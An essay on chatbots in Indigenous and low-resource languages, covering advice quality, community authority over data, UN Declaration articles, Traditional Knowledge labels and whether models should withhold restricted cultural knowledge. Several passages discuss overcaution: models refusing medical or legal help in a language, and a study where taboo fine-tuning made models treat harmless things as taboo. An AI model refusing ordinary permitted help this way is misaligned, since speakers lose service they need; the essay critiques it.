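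Satisfaction was also high in a study of 800 farmers under a programme that built five advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The share of users who would warmly recommend a service exceeded the share who were unhappy by about 60 percentage points. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that poor speech recognition and translation in low-resource languages limited the quality of the whole service. Farmers may not discover until harvest that a recommended planting date was wrong, so these ratings are better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

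*Pezego-HITL* (2026) presents a system that drafts advice on crop problems for an agricultural officer to verify. The 36 farmers surveyed in Ghana said that knowing an officer had checked the draft made them trust it much more. They also asked for support for Twi and the option to speak their questions, and named poor mobile coverage as the main difficulty.

Checking every answer would be expensive, however. Rutunda and colleagues paid experts $9.17 per assessment. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. Checking one answer in a hundred would cost about $130,000 a year and could show whether the system was getting worse, but it would miss nearly all individual errors.

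None of these studies gave some people a flawed answer and others a refusal, then compared how the two groups fared. The claim that imperfect help is better than none is well supported for Kinyarwanda and a few strong models, but mostly untested elsewhere.

### A language for stories only

Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil agrees that all languages have an equal right to every sphere of life. In a lecture that AIthropology Lab describes, she objected to treating a language as culture in the narrow sense, like dance or textiles, because a dance takes place at a particular time, whereas people argue, think and dream in a language. She calls languages "cognitive territories" and regards the systematic violation of linguistic rights as a way of dispossessing people of these territories. MACBA's *Son[i]a #442* (2025), a podcast from Barcelona's museum of contemporary art, similarly introduces her as someone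 who sees language as a political tool and not as heritage.

She says states give Indigenous languages a few small niches in technology, encouraging storytelling apps but not systems for healthcare, justice or public administration. She calls this "glottowashing", which means that an institution appears to accommodate linguistic diversity without doing so. She credits the term to a fellow linguist.

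A cautious chatbot could recreate these niches without anyone intending it. Developers have good reasons to set a high threshold for answering medical and legal questions and a low one for writing stories. A model with weak Ayuujk would then write a folk tale but decline to explain a court summons. Each refusal might be sensible, but together they would leave Ayuujk in the place that Aguilar Gil says states already assign it. Guessing the date of the hearing would not make the language more equal either. Her argument supports spending money on competence in law and medicine first, instead of starting with stories because they are safer.

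She is more doubtful about who would benefit. In her *El País* column of 6 October 2026, as quoted by AIthropology Lab, she said the issue was whether "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". A company that offers a chatbot in Mixtec gains customers and learns what they ask about, while its users can come to depend on a service whose price and rules they can't control, even if the service is good and they are glad to have it.

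Aguilar Gil's alternative is *tequiología*, technology based on reciprocity rather than patents. The name comes from *tequio*, the collective work that people in many Mexican communities do for the common good. She points out that the *milpa*, a traditional system of growing crops, is also a technology, and that nobody pays a licence fee to plant one. She also warns that people who question AI as a means of revitalising languages risk being dismissed as technophobes. But she leaves open how to pursue revitalisation outside capitalism without a purism that prevents anyone from acting.

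Her objection applies less to López's plan than to a project announced two months later. López asked legislators for public money and public archives, although he didn't settle who would own the models. On 6 November 2026, Monarca Lab and the Brazilian company WideLabs said they were training a language model on Indigenous languages spoken in Mexico and expected results in about a year. Monarca's founder, Jessica Peña, told the news agency AFP that the aim was to keep communities from being left out, according to El Economista's *Entrenan en México modelo de lenguaje con IA* (2026).

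The project might take these languages beyond storytelling. WideLabs has built a model for Brazilian Portuguese, which public justice institutions in Brazil use in applications that help people reach legal services. A Mixtec version would be far more useful than another collection of tales. But Portuguese has an enormous amount of text, so the Brazilian success is little evidence of how well the method will work in Mixtec. AFP also notes that speakers of Mexico's 68 or so Indigenous languages tend to live in poor places without access to technology, so the people with the strongest claim to the service may be unable to reach it. AFP's report does not identify the languages in the model, the source of the data or the owner of the finished system, and whether Aguilar Gil's objection applies depends on those details.

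### Would a fluent machine keep a language alive?

Supporters of AI often argue that it can help revive languages as well as widen access. Koc (2025), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation*, lists tutors that let learners practise conversation, custom reading exercises, and automatic transcription of recordings. The evidence is strongest for transcription. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser that Koc reports is 92% accurate, and such a tool can transcribe hours of speech that nobody has had time to write down. It also works from what speakers said, so it has less room to make things up than a chatbot does. But accurate transcription doesn't show that more people now speak Māori, and Koc gives no data on whether any of these tools has increased the number of speakers.

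Marco Martínez makes a strong point in replying that a machine does not pass a language from one generation to the next. Children become speakers because adults use the language with them and they have reasons to answer in it. López's own speech supports Martínez. The children he described already speak Mixtec but hide it because their classmates laugh at them, and a better chatbot wouldn't change that. *Redefining technology for indigenous languages* (2025) names colonisation and globalisation as the main reasons languages fall out of use. People of all ages still use Greenlandic in everyday life, which is a counterexample to any claim that a language needs AI to survive.

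Speakers' claim to access never depended on language revival, which answers Martínez. Nobody judges a chatbot that explains tax forms in Spanish by whether it produces more Spanish speakers. A Mixtec speaker who needs to understand a diagnosis today has the same claim, even if the service has no effect on whether the next generation speaks Mixtec.

Refusals may also discourage parents from passing on their language, though none of the evidence here shows that a chatbot has changed which language parents use at home. If every office, school and phone requires Spanish, parents have a practical reason to raise their children in it, and each refusal adds slightly to that reason. This is plausible and fits what López said about shame, but a chatbot is a small part of a child's world next to teachers and classmates. Developers who promise revival go well beyond what they can support.

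Critics also worry that money for AI will come out of money for teaching. That depends on who is paying. Investors in a language model would probably not have hired Mixtec teachers instead, but a ministry with a fixed budget for Indigenous languages could easily choose to launch an AI tool rather than commit to ten years of teachers' salaries. López's plan avoids part of this problem by including funding for both teachers and archives, though a legislature could still approve only the archives.

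Speakers' time is harder to replace than money. Margaret Yun-Pu Tu, a scholar from Taiwan's Pangcah/Amis people, argues in Policy Options that AI can erase cultures or help to revitalise them, depending on who controls it, and the use of elders' time is a good example. In a language with a few dozen elderly speakers, an afternoon spent recording for a model can take the place of an afternoon with children. Little is lost if the children are in the room and their teacher can use the recording the next day, but the critics are right if the recording goes only to a company's servers.

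## Who has the authority to decide how a model behaves in a language?

A village can decide that its elders will record stories for the school but not for a company. It has much less say over a chatbot that was trained on web text and already writes in its language. Several frameworks support Indigenous peoples' authority over their heritage and data, but extending that authority to a chatbot's answers requires a further argument, because those answers are not a dataset.

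### What the UN Declaration covers

Discussions of who has this authority usually start with the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations General Assembly, 2007). Arguments about AI rely mostly on three of its articles.

Under Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages, oral traditions and writing systems. States must also ensure they can understand and be understood in political, legal and administrative proceedings, through interpreters or other suitable means. The article can support arguments for either answering or abstaining. A people with the right to develop its own writing system can reasonably object when a chatbot spreads a different one. But a Mixtec speaker in court can use the same article to demand translation, and a ministry that switched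 off a working translation tool would have to replace it.

Article 31 has stronger wording. It covers the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, along with the intellectual property in them. Its examples include oral traditions, literatures and medicines, but not languages, so it covers a story more clearly than the verb endings used to tell it. *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and Indigenous Data Sovereignty Guide* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) defines this heritage more broadly, to include languages, down to written words. Wikimedia Australia's staff must follow the guide, but it is not law.

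Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to seek consent before they approve projects that affect Indigenous peoples' "lands or territories and other resources". *Indigenous Peoples and AI* (Kasosi, 2025) argues that data is now a resource, so nobody should use Indigenous data without consent. That stretches the article, whose own examples are minerals and water. Article 32 also applies only to projects that a state approves, and a company can usually release a chatbot without asking any government. The article would fit a hydroelectric dam that powers a data centre much better. Article 11 is more useful for recordings taken without permission, because it requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent.

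Free, prior and informed consent is agreement given without pressure, before the act, and with knowledge of its consequences. Article 10 of the Declaration forbids relocating a people without it, but Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" it, and lawyers disagree about whether a people's refusal is a veto. Janke and colleagues add that people need enough time to decide and should be paid for that time. With a language model, "informed" is the hardest condition to meet, since a developer can rarely predict how good the model's Cree will be or what people will use it for. This is a good reason to ask for consent again before release, when speakers can try the model themselves.

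The Declaration is not a treaty but, in its own words, a "standard of achievement". It places duties on states and gives a community no right to sue a chatbot company. States can give it more force through their own laws, as Canada did in 2021 with an Act that requires the federal government to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. The International Labour Organization's 1989 convention on Indigenous and tribal peoples is a treaty, and *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) cites it for a right to consultation. The convention binds the states that have ratified it, including Mexico, but not companies.

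### Rules written for data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands, cultures and languages. To support this right, the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE complements the FAIR principles, which aim to make research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable under clear conditions. A researcher who follows CARE as well as FAIR has to consider who benefits from sharing a recording and who has the authority to refuse. Neither OCAP nor CARE is law, but a funder, a university or a contract can make them binding on a particular project, and a First Nation can adopt them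 in its own laws.

*Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) describes Māori data as a *taonga*, a treasured possession that people have a duty to protect. Māori data includes data about Māori people, their culture and environments in which they have rights. The Māori data governance model, which Kukutai and colleagues published in 2023, rests on *rangatiratanga* (authority), *whakapapa* (genealogical ties) and *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship). It places decisions with a tribe (*iwi*), a subgroup of a tribe (*hapū*) or another Māori collective, depending on which level is suitable, so it does not assume that one body speaks for all Māori.

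The governance model is guidance and has no legal force. Brown and colleagues connect this kind of governance to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, but a chatbot company in California is not a party to that treaty. They also report that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so the universities can't govern it. The problem is presumably worse for a company that trains on trillions of words from the web.

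Most of these principles have an obvious counterpart for a chatbot, as the table shows.

| Principle | Question about a dataset | Question about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Does the community gain from the research? | Does the community gain from the service? |
| Authority to control (CARE), control (OCAP) | Who decides what researchers collect and use? | Who decides when it answers, and in which spelling? |
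| Responsibility (CARE) | Do researchers report how they used the data? | Does the developer report errors and complaints? |
| Ethics (CARE) | Could the research hurt people? | Could the answers hurt people? |
| Ownership (OCAP) | Who owns the recordings? | Who owns a sentence that nobody has said before? |
| Access (OCAP) | Can people see the data about them? | Can speakers test the model before its release? |
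| Possession (OCAP) | Whose servers hold the data? | Whose servers run the model? |

Ownership is an awkward basis for deciding who has authority over how a model behaves in a language. A community can own a set of recordings, but it is much harder to say that it owns every new sentence in its language.

### From data to answers

Some writers have extended these principles to how models behave. Marivate describes a push for communities to keep ownership of their linguistic heritage and decide how others use it. Brown and colleagues mention a framework that applies the Māori principles to algorithms. Whether the extension is justified depends on the reason for giving a community authority.

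One could argue that people should control what a model does with their words because its ability in their language comes from those words. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). The Māori recordings are only 0.2% of the audio, but they probably account for most of Whisper's ability to transcribe Māori.

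Provenance matters even more for synthetic voices, because a system trained on a person's recordings could make a similar voice say anything. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine report that Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada. It used Scripture recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently against that organisation's terms, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission.

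But provenance gives authority to the people who supplied the data, and they may not be the community. Suppose fifty Māori speakers recorded themselves and let a company use the recordings however it liked. On this argument, other Māori would have no grounds for complaint. The largest text in a language is often the Bible, and a foreign publisher may hold the rights to the translation, so the argument could also give authority to someone outside the community. Mager and colleagues advise developers who have no close relationship with a community to avoid training on its Bible translation, because colonisers used religious translation to change Indigenous cultures.

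A false image or garbled sentence in public affects everyone whose culture it is meant to represent, so one user's permission is not enough. This argument from collective harm applies regardless of where the data came from. Kasosi, who is Maasai, writes that Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated images of Maasai people in a public campaign in 2024. The images showed men wearing a neck ornament that Kasosi says women traditionally wear. He could object without knowing which photographs the model was trained on.

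Accurate output can also do collective harm, and this harm gets worse as models improve. Some communities use their language to keep assembly decisions and strategies private, and Mager and colleagues found that people worried machine translation could expose these discussions. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) introduces the term "productive non-recognition" for cases where a community would prefer a system not to recognise or record its speech, for reasons of privacy, cultural protocol or resistance to surveillance.

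Collective harm justifies protection more easily than it justifies giving speakers a veto over how models use their language. English speakers also put up with bad machine-written text, and few people think they should vote on how chatbots write English. Speakers of a language as small as South Sámi have a stronger case, because they have so little human-written text to outweigh the bad text.

The third argument, from self-determination, applies even if no one takes data or writes the language badly. In October 2006, Microsoft launched Windows in Mapuzugun, a language spoken by about 400,000 Mapuche people in Chile. *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* (Long, 2006) reported that Mapuche leaders tried to take the company to court. They objected that Microsoft and the Chilean government had not consulted them. One of the leaders, Aucan Huilcaman, called the Mapuche the natural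 heirs of the language and said "it is up to us to decide what we do with it", according to mapuche.nl. Ahni, who reposted the news report with approval, wrote that it made no difference whether the software would benefit the Mapuche. Huilcaman also wanted Chile to make Mapuzugun an official language, so he was not asking to keep it out of modern institutions.

This argument is most persuasive when a system makes language-planning decisions, such as choosing a spelling, coining a word for "software" or deciding what to call a people. The translators of Windows had to make such choices deliberately, whereas a chatbot makes them in its replies without anyone having decided. The argument is much weaker when a speaker privately asks for help with a form, which doesn't seem like something a whole people should decide.

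### Can anyone own a language?

Many Chileans thought the Mapuche claim was absurd, Long reported, because they did not think anyone could own a language as intellectual property. Copyright law is little help to those who disagree. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre helped to develop palawa kani, a language reconstructed from six to twelve extinct ones. The Centre reportedly asked Wikipedia to remove an article about it, saying it held the copyright to the language. Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani* reports that Wikipedia refused because, it said, copyright can't stop people from using an entire language. If copyright doesn't protect a language that known people put together, it probably won't protect one that developed over thousands of years.

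Copyright can even give control to the wrong person. In an example from Janke and colleagues, an Aboriginal Elder tells a sacred story to a linguist, who writes it down and so becomes the copyright holder. Seventy years after the linguist's death, anyone may copy the text, even if that harms the community. In July 2026, Australia was considering a separate law on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but Janke and colleagues still described a gap in the law.

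Speakers of endangered languages often see their language as intellectual property passed down from their ancestors, and want people to consult them before using it in public, according to an Australian archive quoted by PARADISEC. But authority over a language does not require owning it. Denmark's language council sets the spelling that schools and public offices must use, but it doesn't own Danish and has no power over how Danes spell in private letters. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports that Māori technologist Amber Craig describes information as something to steward instead of own, though Craig still wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands.

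A stronger objection is that individual speakers have their own right to use these tools. The Declaration protects Indigenous people "as a collective or as individuals", and Article 16 includes a right to access non-Indigenous media without discrimination. A council that made a chatbot refuse to explain a diagnosis in Mixtec would be restricting its own people.

Mager and colleagues' survey supports this objection. They questioned 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas, and 77% said their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. One wrote that nobody had the right to restrict its spread. When asked who should own language data, 29% chose the community, 21% the speakers who took part and 17% the outside research group. The respondents were volunteers contacted online who gave personal opinions about translation,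 so their answers don't show what any community as a whole wants. But a developer shouldn't assume that every community wants restrictions.

The third objection is that facts about grammar are public. Anyone can look up how Greenlandic forms a plural, and copyright protects the wording of a grammar book but not the facts in it. Stopping chatbots from repeating such facts would hurt learners, including Indigenous people who grew up without the language. However, this objection covers only explanations of the language. To write it fluently, models learn from large amounts of text or speech, which people usually produced for other purposes. Publication also doesn't prove that the community agreed or benefited. One survey respondent complained that academics and libraries held recordings that the respondent's own people could not access.

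A community's authority over its data gives it only partial authority over how a model behaves. It has a strong claim to decide whether a company may build a voice or a model from its recordings, and to set the spelling, names and new terms that public services use. It has a good claim to block tools that would expose its meetings. Its claim to restrict a model is weakest when a speaker wants private help from a system that works and was trained on text people gave freely.

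Few chatbots clearly meet that last condition, because developers seldom publish a full list of their training data. If a company took the data without asking, the company should bear the penalty. Making its chatbot refuse to answer in the language would put much of the burden on speakers who did nothing wrong. But letting the service continue on its old terms would reward the company, so the company would at least have to negotiate with the community and pay for what it used.

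### Who speaks for the speakers?

Even when a people clearly has authority, a developer has to find out who can exercise it. South Sámi speakers live in both Norway and Sweden, and each country has its own Sámi Parliament. Suppose one parliament agreed to a chatbot and the other refused. The developer could leave out recordings from the country that refused, but the chatbot's text would still cross the border. Article 36 protects contact between peoples divided by borders, but it does not settle disagreements between their institutions. Each parliament could reasonably refuse the use of recordings from its own side, but if either could veto use of the whole language, it could overrule the other.

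Borders also limit enforcement. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran that their authority ends at the reservation boundary. Guarani raises a different problem, because most of its speakers in Paraguay do not identify as Indigenous. A vote of all speakers would let people with no claim under the Declaration decide, while a vote of Guarani peoples alone would exclude most users.

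A chatbot has to write in some dialect and some spelling. Unless developers intervene, it will probably favour whichever has the most text. Smart and colleagues point out that competing written forms often reflect how religions spread. One person in Mager and colleagues' survey feared that experts would find so many variants unprofitable and try to standardise the language, which would be "a tremendous mistake". A chatbot could avoid some of this by following the spelling in the user's message, if it has learned more than one.

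*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) recommends that dialect communities help decide what language resources contain and how they are released. Some dialects have organised groups that can do this. For others, researchers would have to find representative speakers through fieldwork. Those speakers can explain how people talk, but because they are only a sample chosen by a researcher, they can't give consent on everyone's behalf.

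Speakers who have moved to cities may have no one to represent them. Thinkers from Oaxaca developed the idea of *comunalidad*, which AIthropology Lab describes as a way of life that includes territory, assemblies, community service and collective labour. An assembly gives villagers a real way to decide, but it works much less well for a Mixtec speaker who cleans offices in Mexico City. She may be unable to attend, yet she may need translation at a hospital more often than anyone in the village. The assembly has a good claim to decide who may use recordings made in its village, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a model answers her.

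People in the same community also disagree. In Mager and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 22 participants were positive about translating medicine and health, while another listed medicine, law and science among the topics that machines should not translate. A majority vote might be unfair, because refusals mostly harm people who have no other source of help. Leaders may also have interests of their own. A woman who wants advice about a violent husband might not want male elders to decide whether she can ask for it in her language. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that an emphasis on communal welfare has sometimes restricted individual rights.

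When people disagree, releasing a model for anyone to download should require wider agreement than running a trial that the community can end. A community can lift a refusal later, but a company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Some languages have no representative body. Janke and colleagues advise Wikimedia contributors who don't know whom to ask to start with established Indigenous organisations, such as land councils and language centres, and to avoid approaching families or Elders without a proper introduction. If doubt remains, they recommend leaving the material out. An encyclopaedia loses little by omitting one photograph, but applying the same rule to a whole language would deny service to the people with the weakest institutions. Hausa speakers are not generally considered an Indigenous people, so the Declaration gives no Hausa body special authority over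 a chatbot. A developer should still ask Hausa speakers to help set the chatbot's rules, but it would be consulting them as users rather than seeking their consent as a people.

Proper agreements also require time and trust, as Marivate notes. A company with ten teams, each taking six months to reach an agreement for one language, would need 25 years to cover 500 languages. Chatbots will need some rule for what to do in the meantime.

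### What communities are asking of companies

The First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project included ten questions for technology companies in the document they wrote with Pine, last revised in June 2026. In shortened form, they are:

1. What does the company intend to do, and how does it get consent before it builds and publishes models?
2. Where did the data come from, and did both the copyright holders and the communities agree?
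3. What are its policies on finding data and on developing and publishing models?
4. How do those policies fit OCAP, FAIR and CARE?
5. Does it build long-term relationships with communities, or only consult them for short projects?
6. How do qualified speakers check a model before release, and how does the company verify their authority to do so?
7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
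8. How does it prevent the release of models that perform badly, and how does it respond to objections?
9. Does it pay communities adequately and share the benefits fairly?
10. What has it done for Indigenous languages so far, and why does it want to work on them?

Questions 6 to 8 go well beyond data. Question 8 in effect asks for abstention across a whole language when a model lacks competence, which would be too blunt if it held back a model that reads Cree well but writes it badly. Question 6 asks companies to check speakers' mandates, but some communities have no body that could confirm them. The document also asks companies to leave full ownership of data and models with their community partners and to get consent throughout a project, including before release. It refers to consent from a "community language authority" but doesn't say what to do if there isn't one.

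In a 2024 paper cited under Question 3, Meta employees reported that they had not consulted any Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing their text-to-speech models. In earlier disputes, OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's 2023 request for comment about Whisper, and Microsoft declined to comment on the Mapuche case. Smart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, wrote in 2024 that developers should respect communities that do not want to share data or have their language digitised, but this was the researchers' own position and did not commit Google to anything.

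Twenty years after the Mapuche dispute, Microsoft joined UNESCO and The GovLab, a research centre, in convening a meeting on Indigenous data governance. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that Indigenous leaders, companies and others met in New York on 22 September 2026 to discuss "data commons", arrangements through which communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The GovLab is also running a six-month training and mentoring programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects. None of this binds a company, and a commons that controls access to new data would not change how an existing chatbot behaves.

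UN bodies and researchers differ in how much power over AI they seek for Indigenous peoples. In 2025, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues stressed the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in AI development and governance, according to UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park and Miole, 2026) calls for "meaningful authority" over how AI systems are developed and used. Inclusion is the weaker demand, because a company can include people in a discussion and still make the final decision itself.

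Authority would also have to include the power to decide not to build something. AIthropology Lab criticises an October 2026 UNESCO session on AI and living heritage because the session's questions came from projects where someone had already developed an application. By contrast, at a meeting that May in San Cristóbal de las Casas, in southern Mexico, the network Rising Voices brought together fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol to discuss whether they wanted to engage with AI at all.

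In 2023, Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive of Te Hiku Media, made the best-known demand of this kind when he told Chandran that it was up to Māori to decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak Māori. Jones said the technology could help revitalise Indigenous languages, but Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

His demand is easier to apply to Siri than to a general chatbot. Apple has to choose to add a language to Siri, so it has an obvious moment to ask. A chatbot can learn Māori from web text without anyone at the company deciding that it should, as Google's Gemma seems to have done with Tatar. If Māori people decided against this, the developer would have to filter Māori text out of the training data or fine-tune the chatbot to decline messages in Māori. If one *iwi* wanted the chatbot to speak Māori and another did not,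 the developer would have to choose which *iwi* to follow, because a message in Māori seldom shows which *iwi* its writer belongs to.

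## Should a model withhold cultural knowledge that it has right?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in summer for a story that the people it comes from tell only in winter. Chatbots sometimes invent customs, but this story is real and the chatbot gets every detail right. The storytellers may still think it should not have told the story. A nurse who reads a patient's file aloud in a lift does wrong even if the file is accurate. A model that declined to tell the story would be abstaining because it lacked permission.

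### Knowledge with conditions

Restricted knowledge is knowledge that a community's own rules allow only certain people to hold or tell, or only at certain times. *Using Modern Technologies to Capture and Share Indigenous Astronomical Knowledge* (2014) describes three broad levels: knowledge open to anyone, knowledge that outsiders must negotiate to use, and closed knowledge that is secret or sacred.

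These rules can be described without revealing what they protect. Local Contexts, a nonprofit, publishes Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels that communities attach to digital recordings, photographs and texts. The *TK Seasonal (TK S)* label marks material that people hear or use at a particular time of year, *TK Clan* marks material that depends on clan membership and relationships, and *TK Men General* marks material that usually only men in the community use. There are matching labels for women.

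Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families avoid the name, picture and recorded voice of someone who has died, often for a period of mourning. *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026), a white paper for Wikimedia Australia, begins with a warning that the text may name people who have died. The names stay in the text, and readers can decide whether to continue. A chatbot could also warn users before answering, which would be gentler than refusing, but it would need to know that the person had died.

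### Labels and protocols

A University of Oregon library guide lists 20 Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, which cover where material comes from, what protocols apply to it and what uses the community permits. A community can rewrite the standard text in its own words. The labels don't block access to the material. A community can use Local Contexts' *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)* label to tell users that material already in circulation "was never free, public, or available for everyone", and to ask them to discuss any use first.

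Communities can label material they don't legally own. In March 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories in Maine on wax cylinders, which are now in the Library of Congress. The rights belonged first to Fewkes and then to Harvard University, according to *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026). The Passamaquoddy explain on their website, Passamaquoddy People, that they consider themselves the custodians of the recordings whoever the "legal owners" are, and that the labels make this clearer to outsiders.

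Australian protocols on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) rely on instructions to people rather than markings on files. The lawyer Terri Janke developed the term in a 1998 report, *Our Culture: Our Future*, and many Australian libraries, universities and arts bodies now have such protocols. Under the related guide for Wikimedia Australia, contributors should consider who has cultural authority over an item, where it came from and what harm it could do before deciding whether to publish it, add context or leave it out. This requires a person to judge each item, which is impractical for a company that collects billions of web pages.

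Labels are easier for a program to read, but few communities use them. Local Contexts' *Grounding Indigenous Rights* page listed 51 communities on its labelling system in autumn 2026, while Australia alone has more than 200 Indigenous nations. The lack of a label is therefore very weak evidence that material is unrestricted.

### What a system would need to obey them

When collecting training text, a developer would have to read the labels and leave out whatever they restrict. Text with a condition such as "only in winter" would have to be left out entirely, because the same model answers everyone all year.

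Removing material later is much harder. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. A developer can't remove a story from a finished model as reliably as a file from a repository, and may have to retrain the model.

Labels would be most useful with retrieval, in which a system looks up documents when a question arrives and passes them to the model. The search program could check permissions before the model received any text. Mukurtu, a program for running community archives, already does this for human visitors. It grew out of an archive that the Warumungu community in Australia's Northern Territory launched with researchers in 2007. CIMCC's *Mukurtu Community Guide* (2018) gives the example of an item under two strict protocols, "Women Only" and "Elders Only", which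 only someone in both groups can open. Communities can set access even for single dictionary words, according to UCLA's *Mukurtu* page.

However, controlling access to the archive is not enough if a model learned the material during training. The system would also have to detect restricted knowledge in its own draft answer and determine whether this user is allowed to have it.

| Label | What the system would need to know |
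|---|---|
| TK Seasonal | The season in the place the material comes from |
| TK Clan | The user's clan and relationships |
| TK Men General | The user's gender and community |
| TK Community Use Only | Whether the user belongs to the community |

The date may not be enough to decide whether a chatbot can share seasonal material, because the seasonal label also covers material that people use in response to particular changes in the land. Restrictions based on who is asking are hard to enforce, because anyone can type "I am an elder". An archive can rely on accounts that the community controls, but a public chatbot would have to ask people for their clan and gender, which many would reasonably refuse to give to a company.

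No chatbot or language model in public use is known to apply rules of this kind. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) write in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* that most current AI systems were not designed with the CARE and OCAP principles in mind. Mukurtu, which controls who can open a file, comes closest, but it doesn't generate answers. Connecting a chatbot to an archive with these controls looks feasible, provided the model has not already learned the restricted material elsewhere.

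### How the label gets lost

On a Mukurtu page, the labels appear in a sidebar, and their explanations pop up when a visitor moves the cursor over them, according to Mukurtu's help pages. A program that copies only the page's main text would miss both. Mukurtu's export function keeps the labels, according to UBC's guide to the software, but a company scraping the web doesn't use it.

Research data has the same weakness. Notices are related markers that institutions apply themselves. DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* tells institutions to put the text of a notice in the field for rights information. Anyone who downloads the data without that field gets no warning.

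Careful researchers also discard information about the conditions on which knowledge was shared. Azin and colleagues worked with Inuit partners to find Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, totalling about 31,000 pages. To prepare the text for their software, they removed acknowledgements, tables of contents, figures and reference lists. This is an ordinary way to clean text, and they kept each document's filename and page numbers. But authors often use acknowledgements to thank the elders who taught them and to explain the terms on which the elders did so. A company that cleaned its training text this way could remove the only sign that the material came with conditions.

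Even if a label stayed in the data after cleaning, it would probably be lost in training, because nothing in the finished model connects a sentence in an answer to a specific label. A blogger who leaves out the label when quoting a labelled story also creates another unmarked copy.

Better records would help with new material, though they can't restore labels that earlier scrapers discarded. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025) sets out common ways of recording where such data comes from, and the Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* presents it as relevant to AI. Some users want the same information in the answers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi, who wanted tools that trace the genealogy of a source, an important part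 of Hawaiian cultural practice. A system that could do this could also show the source's label.

### A filter needs to know the secret

A developer could try to block restricted knowledge without relying on labels, but the filter would need a description of what to hide. For that description to be precise, the community would have to list its secrets and give that highly sensitive list to a software company.

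The community could instead supply fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from a recording or text but don't reveal its contents. The filter would calculate the same kind of number from new material and block any match. This could catch exact copies before training, but a story retold in different words would have a different fingerprint. Someone could also uncover a short secret, such as a name, by calculating fingerprints for thousands of likely names until one matched.

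Describing restricted knowledge vaguely reveals little of it, but a filter based on such descriptions would block too much. If it stopped every answer containing "ceremony" and the name of a people, it would refuse a tourist asking whether a public festival was on and a student asking why the government once banned the people's ceremonies. Blocking the name of a woman who had died could hide the court case she won, as well as information about everyone else with her name. People from the community would probably run into the filter most, since they have the most reason to ask about their own relatives and customs. A user could also learn which names the chatbot blocks by trying one after another.

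Training a model to be discreet may have similar side effects. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, giving a man a green hat can imply that his wife is unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 71% of the time when asked directly in English whether such things were acceptable. When a taboo was hidden in an innocent-looking request, a model judge found 87% of Gemini's answers harmful or offensive. Fine-tuning on taboos improved models on both kinds of question but also made them treat harmless things as taboo. Adding training questions based on a survey of people's values reduced this excess caution.

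Teaching a model to withhold restricted knowledge would be harder. The taboo on green hats is not a secret, so researchers could write as many practice questions about it as they liked. To write questions about a secret ceremony, they would have to write down what the model was meant to withhold.

### Can a chatbot withhold what is already in a library?

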